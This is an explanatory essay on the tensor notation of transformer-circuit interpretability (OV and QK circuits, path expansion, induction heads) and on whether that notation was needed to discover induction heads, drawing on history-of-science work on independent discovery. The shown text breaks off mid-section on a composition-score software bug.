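# Transformer circuits described in tensor notation and found again without it

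## Which circuits were described in tensor notation, and what does the notation say?

A transformer circuit is a small group of components inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, that together carry out a computation a person can follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such circuits as they try to work backwards from a network's learned weights to the algorithms those weights implement. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), gave the field much of its vocabulary for language models. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, studied very small transformers and described copying heads, which raise the probability of a token that has already appeared, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. They also described the bilinear form by which attention compares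 two positions in a text. They expressed all of this with tensor products, which are unfamiliar enough in machine learning that the paper includes a short introduction to them. Other researchers have described the same circuits with ordinary matrices, or found parts of them by experiment, so it is an open question how much the tensor products contributed. Answering it requires knowing what they express.

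### The transformer, as far as the circuits need it

A decoder-only language model predicts the next token at every position in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in OpenAI's early model GPT-2. An embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. A stack of layers then adds further vectors to it. Finally, an unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. "Decoder-only" means that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

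Each layer computes an output from the running vector at a position and adds it back to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream. The final vector at a position is therefore the original embedding plus the output of every component, and because W_U is a linear map, the logits are also a sum, with one contribution per component.

A transformer has MLP layers, which work on each position separately, and attention layers, which move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and studied models with zero, one or two attention layers. They also dropped bias terms and folded layer normalisation (a rescaling step before each layer reads the stream) into the neighbouring weights, which works up to a scale factor that varies with the input. The algebra below is exact for these simplified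 models, but in a standard transformer it covers only the routes that run through attention alone.

An attention layer has several heads in parallel, typically twelve in these small models. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the residual stream vector by the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The attention score is the dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j. A softmax over the permitted positions turns the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights form a matrix A, the attention pattern, whose entry A_ij is the share of attention at destination i that goes to source j.

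In standard accounts, such as the one in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the model then concatenates the outputs of all heads and multiplies the result by one large output matrix, which is the efficient way to run it. If we split this matrix into blocks, one block W_O per head, we can write the same product as a sum with one term per head. Each term is that head's contribution to the residual stream.

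### From three steps to one product

Take the attention pattern A as given for the moment. A head then computes its output in three steps:

1. It turns the vector at each position into a value vector: v_i = W_V x_i.
2. It mixes the value vectors across positions, following the pattern: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. It maps each mixture back to the width of the residual stream: h(x)_i = W_O r_i.

Now picture the input as an array with one row per position. Steps 1 and 3 change what is in each row and leave the positions alone. Step 2 blends whole rows and treats every coordinate alike. The symbol ⊗ suits this situation, since A ⊗ W stands for "apply A across the positions and W to the vector at each position". With Id for the identity, which changes nothing, the three steps become, from right to left:

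```
h(x) = (Id ⊗ W_O) · (A ⊗ Id) · (Id ⊗ W_V) · x
```

Tensor products obey the mixed-product rule, (P ⊗ Q)(R ⊗ S) = PR ⊗ QS: the position parts multiply among themselves, and so do the vector parts. Applying it twice collapses the expression:

```
h(x) = (Id · A · Id) ⊗ (W_O · Id · W_V) · x = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x
```

The product W_O W_V has the short name W_OV.

A small case shows what the formula does to actual numbers. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, define A ⊗ B as a block matrix: replace every entry a_ij of A with the block a_ij B. (This is the Kronecker product of two matrices.) Suppose that the text has two tokens and the residual stream has two dimensions. Position 1 can attend only to itself. Let position 2 give three quarters of its attention to position 1 and the rest to itself, and let W stand for W_OV:

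```
A = [ 1     0    ]     W = [ 1  2 ]     X = [ 4  0 ]   position 1
    [ 0.75  0.25 ]         [ 0  3 ]         [ 4  4 ]   position 2
```

For the Kronecker version, stack the two rows of X into one column of four numbers and multiply:

```
              [ 1     2     0     0    ]   [ 4 ]   [ 4 ]
(A ⊗ W) x  =  [ 0     3     0     0    ] · [ 0 ] = [ 0 ]
              [ 0.75  1.5   0.25  0.5  ]   [ 4 ]   [ 6 ]
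              [ 0     2.25  0     0.75 ]   [ 4 ]   [ 3 ]
```

For the plain version, keep X as an array. A multiplies it from the left and blends the rows. W has to act on the contents of each row, so it goes on the right, transposed:

```
A X = [ 4  0 ]        A X Wᵀ = [ 4  0 ] · [ 1  0 ] = [ 4  0 ]
      [ 4  1 ]                 [ 4  1 ]   [ 2  3 ]   [ 6  3 ]
```

Both give (4, 0) at position 1 and (6, 3) at position 2.

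The 4×4 matrix also shows how restricted a head is. An arbitrary linear map on a 2×2 array has sixteen free numbers, whereas this one is built from the eight in A and W. The zeros at the top right keep position 1 from drawing on position 2. The two lower blocks are 0.75 W and 0.25 W, which are the same transformation scaled by different amounts. The source position therefore affects how much of a vector the head moves but not how the head transforms it, and this separation is the main point of h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x.

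Nobody builds the full matrix A ⊗ W_OV for a real model. With the 2,048-token context of the Anthropic models and a residual stream 768 wide, it would have about 2.5 trillion entries, while A and W_OV together have under five million. The rewriting is meant to help people understand the head, and Elhage and colleagues warn that even multiplying out W_O W_V would be a wasteful way to run a transformer.

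The notation shows which quantities in a head are meaningful on their own. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, points out in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors of a product such as W_OV without changing the head's behaviour. The individual coordinates of a value vector are therefore arbitrary, and only the product W_OV matters. The same is true of queries and keys, where only W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K matters.

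Papers differ in the order of multiplication. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat vectors as rows and multiply from the right, so their W_OV is W_V W_O. This is the transpose of the W_OV used here and describes the same head.

### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

A one-layer attention-only model embeds the tokens, adds the output of its heads and unembeds the result. As a product of three stages, with h running over the heads:

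```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)
```

Multiplying out the bracket turns the product of stages into a sum of routes:

```
T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E  +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)
```

This is the path expansion, in which each term follows one route from an input token to an output logit. The first term is the direct path, which goes from embedding to unembedding without passing through a head. It has the identity in the position slot, so it moves no information between positions and can capture at most which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Every other term passes through one head.

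Each such term contains two tables, both with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect of attending to a particular token on every output logit. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score for each pair of destination and source tokens. With 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Nanda's glossary instead uses "QK circuit" for the small matrix W_QK and calls the vocabulary-sized version the "full QK circuit".

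Because A depends on the tokens through a softmax, the whole model is not linear in the tokens, although the expansion looks like a linear formula. Elhage and colleagues address this with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The path expansion thus explains what a model does with the positions it attends to, and the QK circuit is needed to explain why it attends to them.

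In a one-layer model, each head links a source token, a destination token and a predicted token, as in "keep … in mind". This pattern is called a skip-trigram. Because it is split into two tables, heads should make characteristic errors. For example, a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" should also boost "keep … in bay".

### Copying heads and induction heads

Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. In a copying head's OV circuit, a token raises its own logit and, to a lesser degree, the logits of similar tokens. The QK circuit restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly come next. Some heads copy in a looser sense, in which a token doesn't raise its own logit. For example, a tokenizer may have a single token for " Ralph" with a leading space but split "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". Some heads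 at "R" attend back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". The team never settled on one exact definition of a copying matrix and used an eigenvalue test as a working measure.

A copying head in a one-layer model has to rely on what it learned in training about which tokens go together, because it can't detect what came after a word the last time the word appeared in the text. An induction head can use that information, but its circuit requires two heads in different layers.

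Consider the text "James Bond smiled because James", with one token per word. A reader expects "Bond" next. General statistics are a weak guide, since "James" also comes before "Cameron" and "Brown". The circuit gets there as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. It can do this from position alone, whatever the words are. At position 2 ("Bond") it attends to position 1.
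2. The OV matrix of that head adds to the residual stream at position 2 a vector that amounts to "the token before this one is James". Position 3 likewise receives "the token before this one is Bond", and so on along the text.
3. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query at position 5 from the token there, "James". It computes the keys from the vectors that the first head added. The key at position 2 matches the query, so position 5 attends to position 2. The fact that position 2 holds the word "Bond" plays no part in the match.
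4. The OV matrix of the induction head copies the token at position 2 into the stream at position 5, and the logit of "Bond" goes up.

The third step is K-composition, in which the output of an earlier head changes the keys of a later one and therefore where the later head attends. An earlier head can also feed the queries or the values, and feeding the values produces what are called virtual attention heads. K-composition is why the circuit needs more than one layer. Attention scores compare positions in pairs, and before any head has acted, the vector at position 2 contains only "Bond" and perhaps its position number, so nothing in it could mark "Bond" as the word after "James".

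Jordan Taylor built such a circuit by hand in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which draws the same algebra as diagrams of boxes and connecting lines. Taylor used a matrix that always selects the previous position, an identity matrix as the matching rule, and six random vectors repeated three times as the text. The resulting attention fell on the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one, which confirms that the mechanism works as described. It takes experiments to find out whether trained models use it, and Taylor expects real induction heads to be messier, with other terms in the path expansion that the weights have to suppress.

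A second circuit can produce the same behaviour. In Nanda's account of "pointer arithmetic", a first head attends from the second "James" back to the first and copies that token's position number. A later head shifts the number by one and attends to that position. Here the earlier head feeds the later head's queries instead of its keys. This works only in models that keep position information in the residual stream, which the Anthropic toy models did not. In a model like GPT-2, though, a head may attend exactly as an induction head should without making it clear which of the two circuits produces the pattern. Nanda's glossary therefore has separate entries for the behaviour (continuing a repeated sequence), the head that shows it, and the two-head circuit that produces it by K-composition.

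### Why the attention score is a bilinear form

W_OV and W_QK are square matrices of the same size, and it is easy to think of them as the same sort of object. They do different jobs. W_OV takes one vector and returns another. W_QK takes two vectors, one from the destination and one from the source, and returns a single number:

```
score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j
```

The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors separately. Doubling x_i doubles the score, and doubling both vectors quadruples it. (Implementations also divide the score by the square root of the key dimension, a constant that makes no difference here.) For a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys, the score is a sum of 64 products. Each product multiplies a linear function of the destination vector by a linear function of the source vector, so it contributes nothing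 if either factor is zero.

The multiplication lets a head match source tokens to the destination token, which induction depends on. If the score were a sum, f(x_i) + g(x_j), then f(x_i) would be the same for every source at a given destination, and the softmax would cancel it. Every destination would then rank the earlier tokens in the same order. Such a head could favour names or full stops, but it could not attend to "the same token as the one here".

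In a second-layer head, both vectors in the score may already contain information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues write the possible terms as triple products A_q ⊗ A_k ⊗ W, where A_q describes how information moved between positions on the query side, A_k does so for the key side, and W scores the two against each other. The term behind a minimal induction head is Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W, where A_prev is the pattern of a previous-token head. With t_i for the token at position i, as a vector with a one in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, the same term reads:

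```
score(i, j) = t_iᵀ W t_(j−1)
```

If W gives high values to identical tokens, the expression is high exactly when the token before the source equals the token at the destination. In "James Bond smiled because James", the pair i = 5, j = 2 compares "James" with "James", and i = 5, j = 3 compares "James" with "Bond".

### The symbol, the decomposition and the statistics

People who credit or criticise the "mathematical framework" may mean the symbol ⊗, the algebraic decomposition, or the numbers one can compute from the weights using that decomposition. A result can depend on one of these without depending on the others.

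The symbol is the easiest to do without. Ferrando and colleagues present attention heads, QK and OV circuits and a two-layer path expansion in sums and ordinary matrix products, with no ⊗ anywhere in the derivation. Each expression above has a counterpart of that kind:

| What it expresses | With ⊗ | Without ⊗ |
|---|---|---|
| One head acting on its input | (A ⊗ W_OV) x | A X W_OVᵀ |
| The direct path to the logits at position i | Id ⊗ W_U W_E | W_U W_E t_i |
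| The route through one head to the logits at position i | A ⊗ (W_U W_OV W_E) | Σ_j A_ij W_U W_OV W_E t_j |
| The minimal induction score | Id ⊗ A_prev ⊗ W | t_iᵀ W t_(j−1) |

The symbol is useful in practice because A ⊗ W describes the head by itself, whereas A X Wᵀ has the input X in the middle. One can therefore add heads together or chain them without carrying the input along, which saves effort on paper and perhaps makes some patterns easier to notice.

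The algebraic decomposition is a set of statements about the network: the heads' outputs add together, where a head attends can be analysed separately from what it moves, and the logits are a sum over paths. These statements hold in any notation, or in plain English. They may not be useful, for instance when an MLP layer's nonlinearity breaks a path, or when a deep model has so many paths that no small set of them accounts for its behaviour. Elhage and colleagues wrote that most of their mathematical observations already existed in earlier work, and that their contribution was to use them for reverse engineering.

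Weight statistics boil down the matrices of the decomposition to a few numbers, with no text running through the model. One is the share of positive eigenvalues in an OV circuit, as a sign of copying. Another is the composition score. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 it is

```
‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ · ‖W_OV¹‖)
```

where the superscripts number the heads and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It measures how strongly the later head's keys read from the directions into which the earlier head writes. Such a number needs the decomposition, since without W_OV there is nothing to take the norm of. The decomposition does not vouch for the number in return. The Anthropic team later found that a bug in their software had given them a different quantity from the composition score they intended. The corrected figure showed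 more composition than the original had, and the path expansion stood as before.

### Tools that work on activations

Researchers who study circuits by experiment mostly run the model and examine or change its activations, the intermediate values it computes on a particular text. They commonly use four tools. None of these requires a tensor product or a multiplied-out weight matrix, although not all of them avoid the decomposition.

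Ablation removes a component and measures how much worse the model predicts. One can replace a head's output with zeros, its average over many texts, or its value on another text. The method assumes that the rest of the network responds normally to the replacement. Zeros in particular may put later layers in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Later components may also compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair, and an important head can then look dispensable.

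In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and replace an activation in the second run with the corresponding one from the first. If the answer changes from "Italy" to "France", the patched activation carried information that made the difference. Researchers measure the change in output, such as the change in the gap between two logits. The result is only as reliable as the pair of inputs, which should differ in little besides the property under study and usually have to be designed by hand. Ferrando and colleagues note that the literature also uses the names causal tracing, causal mediation analysis and interchange intervention, so the same experiment can be hard to recognise from one paper to the next.

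Path patching limits the replacement to the connection between two components. To test whether a previous-token head affects an induction head through the induction head's keys, one changes the previous-token head's output only where it enters those keys. This works because every component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so one can swap a single term. Path patching therefore assumes the additive residual stream, which is part of the algebraic decomposition, though it doesn't require multiplying W_QK by W_OV. It shares the other weaknesses of patching, including the dependence on well-chosen inputs.

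The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though the model stopped there, and reads off the highest-scoring tokens. It doesn't change the model. A pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced it on the forum LessWrong. The method relies on intermediate layers encoding predictions in the same directions as the final layer. Where they don't, the readout can be meaningless even though the information is present. Applying the same multiplication to a single head's output is called direct logit attribution. It measures which tokens' scores the head directly raises or lowers, but it misses the head's effects through later layers, which are most of what a previous-token head contributes.

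## What would count as finding a circuit again without the notation?

A researcher who runs a model on repeated text and plots where its heads attend can come across an induction head without multiplying any weight matrices together. That might mean that nobody needed the notation. But the researcher may have read *A Mathematical Framework* and known which pattern to look for, or may have spotted the pattern with no idea what produces it. How much such a case proves depends on three conditions:

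1. The finders got there without tensor products, multiplied-out QK or OV matrices, or weight statistics. A finding of this kind is formalism-free.
2. The finders did not know the earlier description and were not looking for the thing it describes.
3. They found the same object, either in its behaviour only or in its mechanism as well.

### Applying the conditions

Whether a finding is formalism-free depends only on the step that led to it. If a team notices a head in a plot of attention patterns and computes its eigenvalues later, the finding still counts. The method can use some linear algebra, as path patching and the logit lens do, provided it does not combine a head's own weight matrices. A stricter rule would exclude almost everything, because a transformer consists of matrices. A team that multiplies out W_O W_V fails the condition even if it uses ordinary matrix notation, though its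 success would be good evidence that nobody needs the symbol ⊗. In such cases, it helps to record which part of the mathematics the team used.

Independence is harder to check, because people rarely list everything they have read or heard. The best-known example of simultaneous discovery in physics is the conservation of energy. In 1959 the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn named twelve pioneers who had each grasped essential parts of it within a short period. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a July 2026 history of science conference, extends the list to twenty and finds that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence of independence. Dates are better evidence, and so is vocabulary, because a team that uses the term "induction head" has learned it from someone else.

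The same episode raises the question of what makes two findings the same. Bowler and Morus (2020), in *The Conservation of Energy*, point out that Kuhn's discoverers described their results in quite different ways, and that "energy" became the word for the conserved quantity only late. Different words need not matter, but some of the discoverers also disagreed about the physics. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that a steam engine does work because caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, passes from a hot body to a cold one without any being lost. James Joule concluded in the 1840s that heat and work turn into each other, and measured the rate of exchange. Both men tied heat to work, but they disagreed about what happens to the heat in the engine.

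Two accounts of a circuit can also agree on its behaviour but not its mechanism. The pointer-arithmetic circuit shows that a head can have the attention pattern of an induction head but produce it differently, so finding the pattern establishes only the behaviour. To establish the mechanism, someone must also show that an earlier head's output determines where the later head attends. For a copying head, they must show that the head's own output makes the token it attends to a more likely prediction, because a head may attend to a token that another component causes the model to predict.

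The conditions give four grades. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | Formalism-free? | Knew the earlier description? | What they found | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with mechanism | Yes | No | Behaviour and mechanism | In 2020 a team wonders how a model repeats phone numbers. It ablates heads one by one, finds two that matter, and shows by patching that one steers the other's attention. |
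| Independent, behaviour only | Yes | No | Behaviour | In 2019 a student browsing attention maps sees a head that looks at whatever followed the last copy of the current word, and notes it as a curiosity. |
| Informed | Yes | Yes | Either | In 2023 a team that has read about induction heads feeds random repeated tokens to a new model and picks out the heads with the expected pattern. |
| Algebra-assisted | No | Either | Either | In 2022 a team multiplies out every OV matrix, ranks the heads by their share of positive eigenvalues, and only then looks at any text. |

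### Why publication spoils the test

No team unaware of the original work found the circuits after 2021, but this is only weak evidence that they are hard to find without the algebra.

The sociologist Robert Merton hypothesized in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those with a single known discoverer (quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, single discoveries are the ones that need a special explanation. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes Merton's explanation by describing them as forestalled multiples, which other people would have made if somebody had not made them first. Many of Henry Cavendish's results remained unknown after his death, so they did not forestall anyone, and other scientists made the same discoveries again.

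*How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy's review of the research, explains why later rediscoveries are hard to find. The people capable of making a discovery a second time are the most likely to hear about the first, and they then have no reason to spend time on it because credit goes to whoever was first. In one direct measurement of this effect that Clancy describes, the number of later patent applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent once the US patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patents. That fall is modest, but patents are notoriously hard to search, while a widely read paper on transformer circuits is easy to find. After December 2021, almost anyone with the skills to reverse engineer an attention head knew what an induction head was.

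A second reason to expect silence, which partly undercuts Merton, is that independent rediscovery seems to be uncommon. Clancy's review puts the chance that another team independently makes the same discovery during a project at about 2 to 3 per cent, based on a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics and records of protein structures. Even if the chance is that high every year, a given result will more likely than not go unrepeated for twenty years. For an important result the rate may be nearer 10 per cent a year, which cuts the chance of twenty years' silence to about 12 per cent. But importance raises the rate only if people can see it in advance, and it is doubtful that many researchers in 2020 would have seen it in the attention heads of a two-layer toy model.

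The ideal test would be a period when capable people worked on the problem and could not have known the answer. Clancy finds such periods in wars. During the First World War, the share of citations that went to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. Interpretability researchers have not been separated in this way, so the nearest equivalent is the time before publication, from the introduction of the transformer in 2017 to December 2021.

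The limits of that window are approximate. Colleagues can hear about a result before it appears, and some people miss results that are already in print. Merton (1963) notes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that published findings have often gone unnoticed until somebody made them again. A paper from 2022 could therefore be independent, but it needs positive evidence that its writers had not come across the earlier work, which is mostly unnecessary for a paper from 2019.

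### How much a rediscovery should change one's mind

Some invented numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose that a team sets out to understand how a model continues repeated text, and that it uses no algebra. Its chance of finding the circuit depends on whether the notation is necessary and on whether the team already knows the answer:

| Invented probabilities of success | Notation unnecessary | Notation necessary | Ratio |
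|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed team | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Informed team | 0.9 | 0.7 | about 1.3 |

The 0.1 allows for luck. The 0.7 is so high because an informed team already knows what to look for, which somebody else discovered using the notation. The last column is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a success favours "unnecessary" over "necessary". Someone who starts at even odds should move to 89 per cent for "unnecessary" after an uninformed success, but only to 56 per cent after an informed one. It would take nine informed successes to outweigh one uninformed success, assuming the nine are independent, which they aren't if all nine teams read the same paper.

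With the same numbers, the absence of an uninformed rediscovery is very weak evidence that the notation is necessary. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that any uninformed team works on the problem after publication. The probability of seeing no uninformed rediscovery is then 0.984 if the notation is unnecessary and 0.998 if it is necessary. Someone who started at even odds and saw no rediscovery would put the probability that the notation is necessary at 50.4 per cent.

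The ratio of 8 is too high if many teams tried and we hear only about the successes. Merton (1963) observed that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. If ten uninformed teams tried and the notation is necessary, there is still a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeded by luck. Learning that somebody succeeded would then carry a ratio of about 1.5, close to that of an informed success. A failed attempt would carry a ratio of 4.5 in favour of "necessary", but people seldom write up failed attempts. One early sighting of an induction head should therefore count for less than 8, and several sightings by unconnected people should count for much more than one.

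### Finding, establishing, communicating

So far "necessary" has meant necessary for finding the circuit. A notation can also help people check that a proposed circuit really produces the behaviour, and help them communicate the result. In any of these roles, the notation is load-bearing if people would have missed the result, reached it later or got it wrong without it, and expository if only the presentation would have differed.

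Informed cases are much more useful for the second role than for the first. A team that has read about induction heads learns little about whether it could have found them unaided. But if it uses patching to show that a previous-token head steers the induction head's attention, it has established the mechanism without the algebra. The team knew which connection to test because it knew the expected answer, though the test could still have come out negative. Agreement between independent finders can't replace such a test, because scientists have sometimes arrived independently at the same error (Merton 1963).

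Finding a circuit and establishing what it does are not always separate steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn*, Kuhn rejected the traditional distinction between the process of thinking up an idea and the logic of justifying it. Circuit research gives his view some support, since one plot of eigenvalues may both suggest that a head copies and be the first evidence that it does. The grades therefore apply to steps in the work, because researchers can find a head without the formalism and then, in the same paper, use algebra to confirm what it does.

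If two notations express exactly the same facts, it isn't obvious what one of them could add to communication. The philosopher Josh Hunt (2020), in *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations*, argues that equivalent formulations of a theory give the same explanations but can differ in the understanding they provide. They differ when a reformulation changes what one needs to know, or what it suffices to know, to present the explanation. Replacing the numeral 5 with V throughout changes neither, so it is a trivial variant. Feynman diagrams, which physicists use to organise calculations of how particles scatter, are not trivial because they let a physicist see that the connected terms are enough and skip a vast number of others that a brute-force calculation would show to vanish.

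Classical mechanics has a similar case. In a system with a suitable symmetry, one of the momenta stays constant. The Hamiltonian formulation describes the system by positions and momenta, so one can replace that momentum with a fixed number and drop a degree of freedom. The Lagrangian formulation uses velocities, and the corresponding velocity has to stay in because it may still vary. Both formulations give the same predictions, but the Hamiltonian one leaves fewer variables to track.

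By this standard, changing A X W_OVᵀ to (A ⊗ W_OV) x looks close to writing the Roman numeral V for 5, since both expressions use A and W_OV. Replacing a head's four matrices with W_QK and W_OV is a larger change, because it removes the arbitrary coordinates of queries, keys and values. Hunt concedes that it is hard to draw an exact line between trivial and non-trivial variants, and the convenience of ⊗ for chaining heads may make the first change less trivial.

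Hunt's main opponent is Kareem Khalifa, who holds that any difference in understanding why something happens comes down to a difference in explanation. On that view, one could say that a reformulation improves people's grasp of concepts such as Lagrangians or tensor products without improving their understanding of the pendulum or the network. Hunt replies that nobody can grasp an explanation without representing it somehow, so a non-trivial difference in how people understand the explanation carries over to how they understand the phenomenon. The reply is persuasive for Feynman diagrams. Whether it works for ⊗ depends on whether the symbol is a trivial notational variant, which the argument can't settle in general.

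Equivalent formulations can still differ in how quickly people find things with them. Hunt notes in *Symmetry and Reformulation* that chemists and physicists can solve many quantum problems without the mathematics of symmetry groups, using elementary methods that require less mathematics but more tedious work. That extra work takes time, and a notation matters to a discovery if the discovery would have come later without it. If finding induction heads without the algebra would have taken another five years, then the algebra mattered to finding them, even though everyone could eventually have done without it.

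## How did the original team find induction heads?

Whether the algebra helped the Anthropic team find induction heads sooner depends on what they were looking at when they found them. There seems to be no dated history of the discovery. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that a solution "emerged" once the team studied a model with two layers of attention heads, but did not say what they were looking at when they found it. The team's own papers and talks are better evidence, but they give two different orders of events, and both may be wrong.

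### Two first-hand accounts

In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues first used the weights of a small model to compute composition scores between its first-layer and second-layer heads, subtracting the scores expected from random matrices of the same shapes. Only one first-layer head stood out. It fed the keys of several second-layer heads, while most other heads composed with nothing. To find out what those few second-layer heads were doing, the team ran them on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, where they often attended to an earlier copy of the token that was about to come next. The team admit that one paragraph is thin evidence, so they also tried random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The paper explains the heads in terms of shifted keys only after presenting these results, then uses an eigenvalue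 test to check whether they match and copy as the explanation requires.

In discussing that eigenvalue test, the team mention almost in passing that they "originally looked at" these heads because of their above-chance K-composition. They worry that the test is circular, since it examines the K-composition term again, but answer that a large term need not have positive eigenvalues. They are right, because multiplying a matrix by −1 leaves its Frobenius norm unchanged and flips the sign of every eigenvalue. A score built from norms therefore can't favour heads that seek out identical tokens over heads that avoid them.

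Chris Olah, who led the project, told the story differently in a Stanford lecture, *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*. Stanford's course schedule dates the lecture to 15 November 2021, five weeks before the paper appeared, and Olah described it as the first public talk on the work. His account began with a puzzle about training. Language models predict late tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more to go on, and this improvement is one meaning of in-context learning. Most of it appears suddenly, within a few hundred training steps, in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

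To find out what the second layer added, Olah first examined a one-layer model, where 10 of 12 heads were copying heads, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV circuits. By the same test, 7 of 12 heads in the second layer of the two-layer model were copying heads. Olah mentioned that one could try to use the expanded QK equation to work out where these heads attend, but looked at one head's attention pattern instead, again on text from Harry Potter, without using a composition score. The head mostly attended to a special token at the start of the text, where it had almost nothing to copy. On repeated text, however, it attended from the "D" of a later "Dursley" to the fragment that had followed the earlier "D".

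In both accounts, a weight statistic (which presupposes the decomposition) shortens the list of heads, a person looks at where the remaining heads attend and sees what they do, and the mechanism is worked out afterwards. The accounts differ over which statistic was used. Both were ways of teaching the material to newcomers, so either could be a tidied-up reconstruction, and so could the part they share.

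### What the credits add

According to the contribution statement in the 2021 paper, Olah discovered induction heads, and the framework grew out of about a year of conversations and experiments among Elhage, Olsson, Nanda and Olah. Experiments on large models also informed the framework, although all the worked examples use small ones. Elhage and Olsson built an internal website where the team could edit a text and see how activations and attention patterns changed. The site isn't presented in the paper, but it is described in the statement as "very important to the evolution of our thinking". Olsson also characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. The team was therefore reading attention patterns by eye while it developed the algebra.

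An induction head is easy to spot in a heat map of its attention on repeated text. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda describes the pattern as a diagonal stripe. Suppose a passage of 100 tokens appears twice in a row. Each token in the second copy first appeared 100 positions earlier, and an induction head attends to the token after that first appearance, 99 positions back. The distance is the same for every token, so the heat map shows a straight diagonal line. (In "James Bond smiled because James", the repeat comes after four tokens and the head attends three back.) A head that attended to the first appearance itself would produce a line one position further back, and a previous-token head would produce one right beside the main diagonal, so one can tell the three apart without knowing anything about their weights.

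Nanda guesses that the team found induction heads before anything else because the heads are easy to spot and because predicting repeated text is such an easy gain for a model that it devotes a lot of capacity to it. Nanda joined Anthropic after the discovery and claims no knowledge of the history. The claim that the heads are easy to spot deserves more weight than the guess about the history, since Nanda has mapped induction heads in 40 open-source models.

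The date of Nanda's arrival also affects how to read the remark about why the team "originally looked at" certain heads. According to the contribution statement, Olah and Nanda carried out the published analysis of the toy models, drawing heavily on earlier experiments, and Nanda greatly improved the team's thinking about how heads compose. If Nanda arrived after the discovery, the team already knew about induction heads during at least some of that analysis. The remark may then describe how they approached one example model rather than how anyone first found an induction head. Olah could still have used composition scores the first time as well.

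It is also unclear whether the heads or the puzzle about training came first. The contribution statement in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) credits Olah with first noticing the "induction bump", a brief bump in the training loss of a two-layer model, and with connecting it to in-context learning. The lecture presents the sudden change as a mystery that the heads explained. The name "induction bump" must have come after the idea of induction heads, but Olah could have seen the bump before or after.

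The team also recorded informal talks for colleagues at other institutions. The introduction to the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos* describes them as very rough early thinking, but they are probably the closest thing to a record made at the time. In a comment on the forum post *Transformer Circuits*, a team member wrote that the 2021 paper covered about the first half of the series, and that a second paper would cover the induction bump and other topics from the second half. Olsson and Elhage later discussed induction heads on The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage*.

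It is unclear from the written accounts which model Olah was studying when he first saw an induction head, and whether a number or a picture drew attention to it. A picture is more likely if the model was large, because the team found the weights of large models much harder to analyse. The heads may therefore have been found with or without the algebra, and anyone who cites the discovery as proof that the mathematics was needed is relying on the order in which the paper presents the material.

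### The bug in the composition score

The software bug in the composition score distorted the diagram that opens the paper's account of induction heads. It came from a shortcut for handling large matrices. A head's W_OV is 768 by 768 in these models, but it is the product of a 768 by 64 matrix and a 64 by 768 matrix, and computing with those two is much faster. Moving the last matrix of a product to the front leaves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so one can often get them from a 64 by 64 matrix. The team's software library used this identity, but also applied it to the Frobenius norm, for which it doesn't hold.

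Two small matrices show the difference:

```
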